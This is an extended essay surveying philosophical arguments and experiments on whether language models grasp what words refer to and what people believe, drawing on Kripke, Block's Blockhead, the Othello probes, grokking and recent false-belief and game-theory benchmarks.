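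Models might also inherit reference from the people who wrote their training text. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, a name refers to someone because a chain of speakers leads back to the moment when that person received it, regardless of what the latest speaker knows. Mandelkern and Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell it, Lucy had never heard of Peano before she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. Yet when she repeats the claim to her maths teacher, she is saying something about Peano. The words in a model's training text also have histories of use, and the model might acquire reference along with them.

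Kripke added the condition that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same person. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are not talking about the emperor. Defenders of inherited reference disagree about whether this condition matters for a model. Koch holds that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because developers build it to carry on past patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and allows that plain repetition can pass a reference on. Both have to explain how a model can also name something new, such as part of a picture it has just made from typed characters, which has no earlier uses from which to inherit a reference.

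Even if a model's words inherit their reference, this gives the model very little understanding. Lucy can talk about Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is about pesticides, though the photocopier understands nothing. Similarly, a model could produce a sentence that really is about grief without understanding grief.

Millière and Buckner describe Mollo and Millière's proposal, which concerns inner states rather than words. It draws on a theory that philosophers developed for animals. Certain nerve cells in a frog fire when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. Evolution kept this mechanism because it helped frogs catch flies, so its function is to track flies, and firing at a bee is an error. If the firing meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken.

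Training also keeps some mechanisms and discards others, depending on how well they serve the training objective. If the objective is only to predict the next token, the functions of these mechanisms may concern only text, such as tracking whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback changes this. People who rank a model's answers tend to prefer accurate ones, so some inner states survive because they helped the model produce accurate answers. Those states would then have the function of tracking facts about the world, and they could misrepresent those facts.

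This is the most promising of the three proposals because it explains both what an inner state is about and how it could be mistaken. But it depends on what the feedback rewarded. People who rank answers can reward only what seems accurate to them. When the question is about capital cities, what seems accurate usually is accurate. When the answer is a reply to an unhappy stranger, they can judge how understanding it sounds but usually cannot check whether it is right about the stranger. Such training might produce states whose function is to track what sounds understanding.

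### What pictures add

Many current models also train on images, but Mollo and Millière's view implies that this isn't enough to solve Harnad's problem. On their view, whether a model represents the world depends on what its training selected for, so neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient. For example, a network that learned to pair photographs with captions might have only the function of pairing them.

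Pictures help in other ways. A photograph of a bridge depends on light from the bridge, so it gives the network a second connection to the bridge that doesn't pass through anyone's words. It also makes Nissani's coincidence harder to imagine, since the ants would also need matching photographs. The benefit for understanding people is less clear. A picture can show what crying looks like, but writing is probably a better way for someone to explain why they have stopped setting the alarm.

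### What training rewards and what it produces

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model could at most have beliefs about tokens looks like an example of the redescription fallacy, the mistake of taking a system's training objective for a full description of it. Knowing that a school gives pupils a mark for every correct sum doesn't tell us whether a pupil adds, has memorised the answers or copies from a neighbour. Millière and Buckner add that reasoning from the training objective ignores the later training, in which developers reward other things, such as helpfulness.

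How a model was trained is still evidence about what it has learned. Mathematicians can prove that networks of a given design cannot solve certain problems, and a model that produces plausible chess moves is less impressive once we know that its training text contained thousands of games. We also can't assume that a model formed a picture of the world just because one would have helped it predict, since it may really be copying its training text.

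*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that an inner state represents something if it meets four conditions: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour towards the thing that survives small changes in the circumstances, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour. A map of Toronto, for example, carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink the printer had in stock. It represents the streets for someone who uses it to find their way around Toronto, but it would not represent them for someone who used it only to mop up milk.

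Yetman measures information as the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose a text is equally likely to be about the Golden Gate Bridge or the Brooklyn Bridge, which is one bit of uncertainty. If a pattern in the activations leaves us 90 per cent sure which bridge it is, about 0.47 bits remain, so the pattern carries about 0.53 bits. Yetman takes no position on whether models represent the world or only features of text, so showing that a state meets all four conditions would not necessarily answer that question.

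### From a bridge to a game to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz support each of their three tiers of understanding with experiments on networks. Their main example of conceptual understanding is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers described in 2024. A pattern that activates when a text mentions the bridge might be a feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, so the researchers checked what else activated it. Only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it fully, although similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco could activate it weakly.

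In the steering experiment, the model claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the pattern can influence behaviour in a way that fits its apparent content. But the researchers forced the pattern far beyond its normal range, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much the pattern contributes to an ordinary conversation.

The researchers found millions of other features in the same model. One, for transport infrastructure, responded to trains, tunnels and wormholes. In 2025, another study described a feature for eyes that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to lines of code that draw eyes. This is hard to explain if features reflect only which words appear together, because the colon and the code are not much alike as text, though people use both to depict eyes. Researchers still dispute how reliably their main tool for finding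 features recovers the ones a network actually uses.

Beckmann and Queloz use the board game Othello to discuss state-of-the-world understanding. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change to the player's colour. A list of moves records where each disc was placed, but not its current colour.

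In 2023, Li and colleagues reported training a small language model on such lists, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening they had excluded from training, which removed about a quarter of the possible games. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations, and the best were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When they changed the activations to represent a disc as the other colour, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. Li compares the model to a crow that listens to two friends playing and starts to call out legal moves. We might think the crow was only mimicking them until we found seeds on its perch laid out like the board, and saw that moving the seeds changed its calls.

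This is some of the best evidence against the idea that text gives a learner only words and not what they are about. The text never included the board, but the model developed an inner state that tracked it because the board had shaped the moves.

Later studies confirmed the main finding and complicated it. Li and colleagues had needed fairly powerful probes, which might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. In the same year, Nanda and colleagues showed that much simpler probes worked if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar boards inside larger and newer models. But Nanda's team also found that the model relied less on its board towards the end of a game, when cruder methods may have been good enough. A 2024 analysis found that the model used a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of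 rules for particular squares in particular situations, instead of one consistent procedure. Millière and Buckner add that it is more controversial whether ordinary language models track the real world in this way.

Principled understanding requires a rule that replaces memorised cases. One example is modular addition, which Kim also cited against the Chinese Room. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on sums that wrap around at 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It soon got every training example right and nearly every new one wrong, as expected if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to almost 100 per cent. The training included a penalty for large weights, which favoured a compact method over a long list of answers. By switching off parts of the network, the researchers found that the new method had formed gradually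 alongside the memorised answers, which then disappeared.

The method treats each number as a position on a circle with 113 steps. To add 55 and 71, it turns 55 steps and then 71 more, which goes once round and stops at 13. It carries out the turns with formulas from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

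The score is highest when c is correct. Each k is the speed of a different circle, and the network used five. We can see why one is not enough from two circles, with speeds of 1 and 20 chosen for illustration:

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | Circle with speed 1 | Circle with speed 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.58 |

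13 is hard to tell from 14 on the slow circle and from 30 on the fast one, but only the correct answer does well on both.

This impressive result shows more about learning a rule than about learning what words are about. The same weights would work just as well for a calendar with 113 days, and nothing inside the network makes its numbers stand for days or for anything else. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's objection about "and" applies here too. The bridge feature has an advantage over the circles because it came from text and pictures that people produced about one particular bridge. The strongest argument that a language model can learn what words are about therefore combines structure with history. Training gives the model inner states that fit the world in some respects, and the causes of the training data help to determine which world, and which bridge, those states fit.

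### The shortcuts that remain

The small network discarded its memorised answers, but large language models generally do not discard theirs. Studies of addition in larger models found methods that also use several cycles at once, alongside rougher ones. When a Claude 3.5 model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the answer at around 92, while others calculated the last digit, and together they produced 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare a model to an enormous committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

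A language model's less reliable mechanisms sometimes prevail over its more reliable ones. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument whatever the argument is about. Yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than an equally valid one that apples are fruits, because what they had learned about apples outweighed the logic. Millière and Buckner note that people are biased in a similar way, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better than models at overriding a shortcut in favour of a principle that explains more.

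In 2025, Merullo and colleagues separated some of these mechanisms by removing the weights that mattered only for particular inputs and keeping those that the model used across many. The altered model recited less text from memory and did worse on factual questions when it had no source, but it largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that general mechanisms exist and do not depend entirely on memorised ones, but we still cannot tell from this which kind produced any given answer. A model could have learned a good deal about why people let their routines go and still answer a user with a stock question because the message resembled thousands of others.

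### Someone who is not in the training text

People had been writing about the Golden Gate Bridge for decades before anyone trained a language model, but the training text probably contains little or nothing about the user unless they are well known. It describes millions of other people who stopped setting their alarms, but the model's only information about this user comes from the conversation.

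Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a related problem with names. If a name refers to whoever was the main source of what a model learned about it in training, a chatbot that tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score might be talking about a famous boxer. The obvious reply is that the name in this conversation comes from the customer or his bank, not from articles about boxing. Models can also tell such people apart. Millière and Buckner describe research from 2023 which found that models use label-like vectors to link each individual in a text to the right facts.

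Learning about a user may be a little like learning about Harnad's zebra. If training has given the model some grasp of alarms, mornings and low moods, it can combine them into a description of someone new. It also has to keep that description up to date, as the Othello model did with its board. But no list of messages determines a person's state of mind the way the rules of Othello and a list of moves determine the position of every disc.

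Suppose two people write, "I'm fine, I just stopped setting the alarm," after identical conversations. One has retired and is enjoying it, and the other can't face the day. The model computes the same activations for both. Nissani invented a civilisation of ants to make the same text fit two different realities, but for a single message, two ordinary people are enough. The model's inner state may still be about whichever of them is writing, because that person caused it. But the model cannot represent them differently until one of them writes something the other would not, so it has good reason to ask whether the person no longer needs to get up or finds it hard to.

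## Why can conversation alone not settle the matter?

A model cannot distinguish a happy retired person from a miserable one if both have sent it the same messages. Similarly, the user cannot tell whether a good reply came from a detailed inner picture of them or from a trick that happens to produce the same words. Some people think the user need not worry about this, because good conversation is the best evidence of a mind that anyone ever gets.

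### The lifelong pen-pal

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt". The mathematician Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that by this standard the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the same is true of another person. Two people could each go on believing that they think and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this forever, Turing wrote, we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

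Turing thought we should judge machines by a similar standard, so he replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. He did not deny that consciousness is mysterious, but he didn't think we had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, thought the game was only a metaphor. In 1992 he asked readers to imagine a lifelong pen-pal they had never met. He argued that they could still infer that the pen-pal had a mind, and that it would be arbitrary to deny this only because he turned out to be a machine. In *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem* (1991), Harnad treated having a mind and understanding as the same thing, so he would have said that the pen-pal understood the letters too. He still wanted a harder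 test, in which a machine would also have to do the other things people can do.

Harnad is right that "it's a machine" is a poor reason to change our minds about an old pen-pal. But once we know it's a machine, we can ask how it writes its letters, and the answer might give us a better reason.

### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses flawlessly by a hopeless method. He first considered ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for key words in what people typed. If someone wrote "My father is afraid of everybody," it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block concluded that we should not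 define intelligence by what convinces a judge, because judges are easy to fool.

Block therefore gave his opponents a stricter definition. A system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to anything anyone might type, even if no one thinks of typing it. ELIZA fails this test, but his own machine passes.

People could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which at least one party always responds sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the user answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C, and types its fourth sentence. It can continue for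 the full hour without a bad reply, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead.

If a user told Blockhead about the alarm, its reply might well be the question of whether they had nothing to get up for or found it hard to get up. But a programmer would have thought of that question long before, and Blockhead would only be matching sentences and reading out the next one. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He adds that Blockhead would be no more intelligent if its list had come about by cosmic accident, without any programmers.

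Even a toy version would be enormous. Suppose that the vocabulary has 1,000 words and a whole exchange is 20 words long. There are 1,000 possibilities for each word, so the number of possible exchanges is:

1,000²⁰ = (10³)²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so storing the table at one entry per atom would take billions of Earths. The programmers could leave out nonsense entries, such as "alarm" twenty times in a row, but this would help little with longer conversations. Block supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. This gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

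Block replies that his machine, Blockhead, only has to be logically possible, because his opponents are making a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were the capacity to reply sensibly, a machine with that capacity but no intelligence would be a contradiction, like a four-sided triangle. Blockhead is not a contradiction, even though it is impractical.

### From the table to real chatbots

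If Block is right, whether a system understands depends on how it produces its replies as well as on how good they are. Someone with an ability-based account of understanding must either accept that Blockhead understands its user or add a condition about where the ability comes from.

Blockhead does not show that a system must work as we do to understand. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians had never been intelligent.

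It also does not show that a chatbot is a Blockhead. GPT-4, a model from 2023, has about 1.7 trillion weights by some estimates, and even the toy table has more than 10⁴⁷ entries for each weight. A language model is far too small to store a reply to every conversation, so like the finite rule book in Choi's argument, it needs methods for cases that nobody has written down. Block's argument concerns the concept of intelligence, so it does not depend on whether Blockhead could be built. But the impossibility of building it matters a great deal to someone using a real chatbot, because a system of limited size that replies well to unfamiliar messages must be doing something better than looking them up.

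Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) go further in *Do Zombies Understand?* and argue that conversation would always expose a lookup table. People can produce infinitely many meaningful texts, but a finite machine can memorise only some of them and would have to fail on the rest. But people are finite too, and Block points out that nobody could pass a conversational test lasting five hundred years, so a table that covered everything a user could type in a lifetime would do as well as a person.

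A more realistic worry is a hybrid that Block also mentions, which combines a modest stock of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. He notes that it would not have to be perfect, since people misread questions, get bored and ramble. We cannot tell from the size of the table whether a chatbot is a much better hybrid of this kind, and the "motley mix" of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz describe leaves the possibility open.

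### What the horse knew

In 2023 a team at Microsoft gave GPT-4 a wide range of tasks, some based on psychological tests, and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski, in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (2024), agrees that the results are impressive but objects to the method. If a child passes a test of whether she can follow someone else's false belief, we can conclude that she has thought about it, because we already know from evolutionary biology and from looking at brains that hers resembles an adult's. We have similar, if weaker, reasons to trust tests on crows. We don't have these reasons for a language model, and it has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so the same score is weaker evidence that it has thought about the belief.

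We can put this in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × P(reply if the model understands) / P(reply if it uses a shortcut)

Suppose we start with even odds that a model understands what the user means about the alarm. If a model that understands would ask a good question 90 per cent of the time, and one using a shortcut would ask it 60 per cent of the time, a good question raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1. Now the user adds that the baby wakes everyone at five anyway. If an apt reply is 90 per cent likely with understanding and 10 per cent likely with the shortcut, getting one raises the odds to 13.5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can learn more from one surprising turn in a conversation than from an hour of sympathetic replies. But if some shortcut would produce the same replies as understanding to everything we try, the two probabilities are always equal and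 conversation can't change the odds.

Grzankowski's best-known example of such a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Asked to multiply seven by two, he would tap fourteen times. Investigators tested him with and without blinders, and with questioners who did or did not know the answer. His success depended on whether the questioner knew it. Hans was reading small, unintentional cues from the people around him.

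The investigators found this out without looking inside the horse, so Grzankowski's example also shows how much behaviour can reveal. But they did it by controlling what Hans could see, not by asking him more sums in front of the same crowd. Someone who only chats with a model is in the same position as the crowd. The investigators also had some idea of what to look for, whereas a language model may use shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

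Looking inside a model can reveal how it produced an answer. Grzankowski describes a 2022 study in which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had to finish sentences with the right name. One sentence said that John and Mary had been shopping and that John gave some milk to someone, but stopped before the recipient's name. John's name had appeared twice and Mary's once, and the model completed it with "Mary". A person might get there by noticing that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. The researchers traced the model's answer to a set of components that found the names, dropped any that appeared twice and produced the remaining one. Grzankowski considers this closer to mechanical pattern matching than to thinking. He contrasts it with the Othello model, whose internal representation of the board he takes as a sign of something better than lookup.

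The discovery also suggests a test we could run from outside, which we might never have thought of otherwise. If the sentence mentioned Mary twice as well, this method alone would leave no name to choose.

Examining a model's internal processes can help only if we have some view about which processes count as intelligent. Grzankowski does not claim to know exactly which ones do, but his case for examining them does not require a complete theory. We can recognise a bad way of getting the right answer, as Hans's investigators did, before we agree on everything a good way involves.

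### If it predicts, why ask for more?

Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, reject the search for "real" understanding behind the behaviour. They draw on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. If we see someone running towards a bus stop, we can suppose that they want to catch the bus and predict that they will wave to the driver, without knowing anything about their nerve cells. Van Dijk and colleagues think the usefulness of such predictions justifies talk of beliefs and desires, for people and machines alike. It can help to suppose that a model "knows" how to do something or "confuses" two words, but not that a Mars rover wants to land, because physics gives us better predictions of the landing.

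This is a good defence of the way people ordinarily talk about chatbots. A user who says "it understood what I meant" may just be predicting, correctly, that the next reply will fit. The view also lets us reject some attributions while keeping others. If the same user thinks the chatbot is worried about them, they might expect it to keep wondering how they are after the conversation ends, and that prediction would be wrong.

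Blockhead causes more trouble for it. If we credited the machine with Aunt Bertha's beliefs and desires, we could predict its replies as well as we predict hers, so we would seem to have the same justification in both cases. Dennett himself wanted to exclude Blockhead. Block reports that Dennett proposed an amendment requiring a system to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Blockhead's search does grow exponentially, because each extra sentence multiplies the number of conversations on its list. Block answered that the amendment concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system.

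Van Dijk and colleagues also allow that scientists may want more than successful prediction. A scientific account of a model's mental states should be simple, explain a wide range of cases and fit with what we know about brains. They do not object to studying a model's activations, either. On their view, a user can say "it understands me" while researchers continue to investigate what makes the phrase useful.

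### Two ways to explain the replies away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) starts from Harnad's pen-pal example. It holds that if something converses like a thinker, it is reasonable to treat it as one until we find a reason not to. The paper examines two reasons that sceptics offer and finds neither decisive.

One is that models fail when the task changes. Imagine a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's. The tutor will start to wonder whether she has memorised the answers. Sceptics reason in the same way about models:

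1. If a model has some ability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. It fails on a task of that type.

Therefore, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that it has it.

Critics have used this argument against models that pass tests of theory of mind (the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings to others), because the models sometimes answered wrongly after small changes to a story.

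Grzankowski and colleagues reply with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the knowledge and reasoning a system has available for a task, and performance is what it manages to do on a given occasion. A tired speaker can get a sentence wrong without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, language models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a tokeniser may split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", so the network never receives the individual letters. The error may therefore come from the form of the input rather than an inability to count.

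An explanation that excuses a model's failure as a performance error needs to make predictions we can test. Otherwise, a sceptic could complain that we can excuse any failure this way. If tokens are the problem, a model should do better when someone types the word with spaces between the letters. If a model asks the parent of a newborn whether they have nothing to get up for, we need a similarly specific explanation before we call the question a performance error.

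People also make errors that look like a lack of understanding. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says of his injured son, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In examples from 2024, models still gave this answer when the story said that the mother had died in the crash. One commentator took this to show that AI only regurgitates. We don't draw that conclusion about people who answer "two", but the comparison doesn't show that the models were reasoning.

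It is also hard to say what should count as a new task. If a story differs from one in the training data only in its characters' names, the model may in effect have seen it before. But there is no agreement on how different a story must be to count as new, and people also do better on problems that resemble familiar ones. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against an ability, but they reject the inference from a few odd failures to the absence of that ability.

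The other sceptical strategy appeals to how a model came to behave as it does. One version holds that a model's training explains its behaviour without reference to a mind. If a chatbot writes "I feel sad", we need not suppose that it feels anything, because it learned from text in which people describe their sadness.

Grzankowski and colleagues say that explaining a model's output without a mind counts against understanding only if that explanation competes with one that includes a mind, and is better. Often the two don't compete. We can explain why someone reached for a glass by their nerve cells or by their thirst, and both explanations can be true. Similarly, predicting the next token after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" may be a way of reasoning about Socrates. An explanation without minds is simpler, but "it's just predicting tokens" fits any output,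 including a wrong one, so it doesn't help us predict what the model will get right. If we suppose instead that the model can keep track of what people believe, we can expect it to succeed on other tasks and check whether it does.

They make an exception for reports of experience, where they find it plausible that the training data fully explains the words and competes with the idea that the model feels something. This seems right, and it means that "I feel sad for you" is much weaker evidence about a model than an accurate guess at why the user is sad.

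Emily Bender and colleagues made another version of the argument in 2021. They claimed that a language model's text cannot come from any model of the reader's state of mind, because its training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Grzankowski and colleagues answer that, to draw that conclusion, we would need to know both that this kind of history is necessary for understanding and that models have not learned to represent people's minds in some other way. A network might learn to do so because it helps to predict what people write, or because people give higher ratings to replies that suit them. We can't tell whether a trained network has learned this just from what its developers trained it to do or from how well it seems to know us.

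## How well do models judge what people believe, want and feel?

John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is out, someone moves the book to a basket. When John comes back for his book, where will he look?

John will look in the box. To work this out, you have to keep track of both where the book is and where he thinks it is. Psychologists call this a false-belief task and have used it since the 1980s to study when children acquire theory of mind. Young children tend to answer "the basket", where the book really is.

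A language model might answer "the box" without representing what John believes. Its training text probably includes many discussions of such stories, often with the answer, and the character usually looks where the object used to be. A model that had learned only this pattern would pass, but it would fail if John stayed in the room and watched someone move the book, because he would then look in the basket. Careful researchers therefore pair each story with versions in which the character knows the truth.

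### Early successes and a transparent bag

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved 93 per cent of false-belief tasks, a result that *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) compares to the level of a nine-year-old. He published a stricter version of the study in 2024. Keller and Eisenmann explain that a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, so that models could not have memorised them. To solve a task, a model also had to get eight variants of the story right, including some in which the character was not mistaken. GPT-3.5 solved only a fifth of these tasks, while GPT-4 solved three quarters, about as many as six-year-olds do.

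Tomer Ullman showed that a small change could make a model fail a task it had passed. In one standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. He argued that failures like this should outweigh a good average. That might be too strict as a general rule, since people also make odd mistakes when a story resembles one they know. But this failure is stronger evidence than a slip over an unusual name, because the task depends on whether the person can see into the bag.

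In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and beat them on irony, but it did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. When the researchers changed the question, GPT-4 could often work out which explanation was likelier, so its errors came more from reluctance to commit to an answer than from poor inference. A chatbot that replies to a sad message with a vague question may also be cautious rather than unable to infer what the person feels.

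These models are now old, and the dispute has also changed the tests. Sclar and colleagues built ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which models misjudge what a character believes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored much lower on these stories.

### What newer story tests find

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models whose weights are public. Their 192 passages came from 12 scenarios like the one about John's book. Each passage mentioned both places twice, and the researchers varied which came first and which came last, so a model could not succeed just by repeating the latest one. They stopped before the final word and compared the model's probabilities for the two places:

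log odds = ln P("box") − ln P("basket")

If a model gives "box" a probability of 0.06 and "basket" 0.02, the log odds are about 1.1, which counts as an answer of "box" because the number is positive. Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the object being moved. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.7 per cent for 613 people. Most of the models were small, and larger ones generally did better, so we can't infer much from these scores about the largest commercial models.

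The study also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief after "John thinks the book is in the…" than after "John looks for the book in the…". This makes sense, because we often say that someone "thinks" something when we suspect they are wrong. The effect was about as large in people as in the models, so exposure to language could explain it. But people responded much more strongly than any of the models to whether John had seen the book being moved.

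People scored 82.7 per cent, so adults are not perfect at this either. As *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, Birch and Bloom found in 2007 that adults who know where an object is overestimate the chance that a mistaken character will look there. A model without this bias would do better on the test but might be worse at predicting what real people will assume about each other.

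A model can also give a correct answer while misjudging what someone believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model might correctly say that Bob will look in the box, yet also say that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob has no reason to believe that, because he doesn't know she moved it.

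Bawatneh and colleagues asked models to list everything each character believed in 895 stories from an earlier collection, *ToMBench* (2024). They scored the lists with F1, a measure that falls if a model leaves beliefs out or adds wrong ones. The best model scored 61.6 per cent. Models were much better at labelling beliefs already listed for them, getting up to 86 per cent of labels correct. They had particular trouble working out which characters had access to which facts.

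The first of these scores may make models look worse than they are. The researchers needed 22,343 reference beliefs, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write them after checking candidate models against people's work on 21 stories. A low score could partly reflect a difference in which beliefs the two models listed. Still, the error about Bob matters for a chatbot. A user who writes, "She'll think I'm ignoring her," is describing a belief about a belief, and the model needs to get both right to give good advice.

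### Predicting someone and adapting to them

In all these tests, the model answers questions about characters it never interacts with. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to a particular partner. If a friend tells you that Sundays are the worst, predicting that they will be low on Sunday shows literal theory of mind, and ringing them that day shows functional theory of mind. We usually assume that people who have one also have the other.

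Riemer and colleagues found a simple case where they did not. Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. If the opponent always plays rock, the right response is to play paper for the rest of the game. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured how much a model lost per round by not playing perfectly:

average regret = (1/T) Σ (best possible reward − actual reward)

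Here T is the number of rounds. A player who chooses at random has an average regret of about 1. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8 per cent of the time when asked, but its regret in play was 0.97, almost the same as random choice. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05.

This is no longer true of the best models. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,099 runs of several models with 251 people in two games. In one, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by shirking when the employer doesn't inspect and working when it does. The employer was a program that took into account how its choices would affect the player's expectations. In some runs,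 the researchers told the model to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

| Model | Average payoff, ordinary instructions | Average payoff, told to predict first | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | Not tested |

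GPT-5 and the prompted GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. Gemini earned much more when it predicted first, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Without the extra instruction, DeepSeek shirked in nearly every round, which an employer can easily exploit. Predicting first may have helped some models mainly by getting them to vary their choices, so a better payoff does not necessarily mean the model understood its opponent better.

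GPT-5's results in rock-paper-scissors are harder to dismiss. It played programs that reasoned about the player to different depths, and it earned more than people did against every one. As the programs became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse and GPT-5 did slightly better. GPT-5 had one advantage, because it could reason before answering while people had three seconds to choose. Even so, GPT-5, an August 2025 model, adapted to its opponents, which Riemer's models had failed to do in a far easier game.

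*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the false-belief task by asking models to create a false belief. A model might have to make Liam think that a folder is in the break room when it is in the lobby. One solution is to bring Liam into the break room while the folder is there, send him out and then move it to the lobby. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat a group of 40 people.

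GPT-5 did about as well on these false-belief tasks, where it had to act, as it did when answering questions about the same situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times lower when it had to act than when it answered questions, a drop that would reduce a 90 per cent success rate to about 53 per cent. GPT-5's results varied more than people's when the researchers changed the story's setting, for example from a hotel to a military base, even though the change didn't affect what anyone could see or know.

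Cooperation seems to be harder. In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) had models control characters in a simulated house. Each character had private information and could send only a few messages. For example, one character might put a bowl on a table, and another might have to confirm it was there. The first then had to realise that the second could not see the bowl. The researchers removed any task that models failed even with all the information, so the remaining difficulty was mainly in working out who knew what. None of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any of the hard tasks on all three attempts. Yet when the researchers asked directly what a character knew, the models were right 45 per cent of the time on average.

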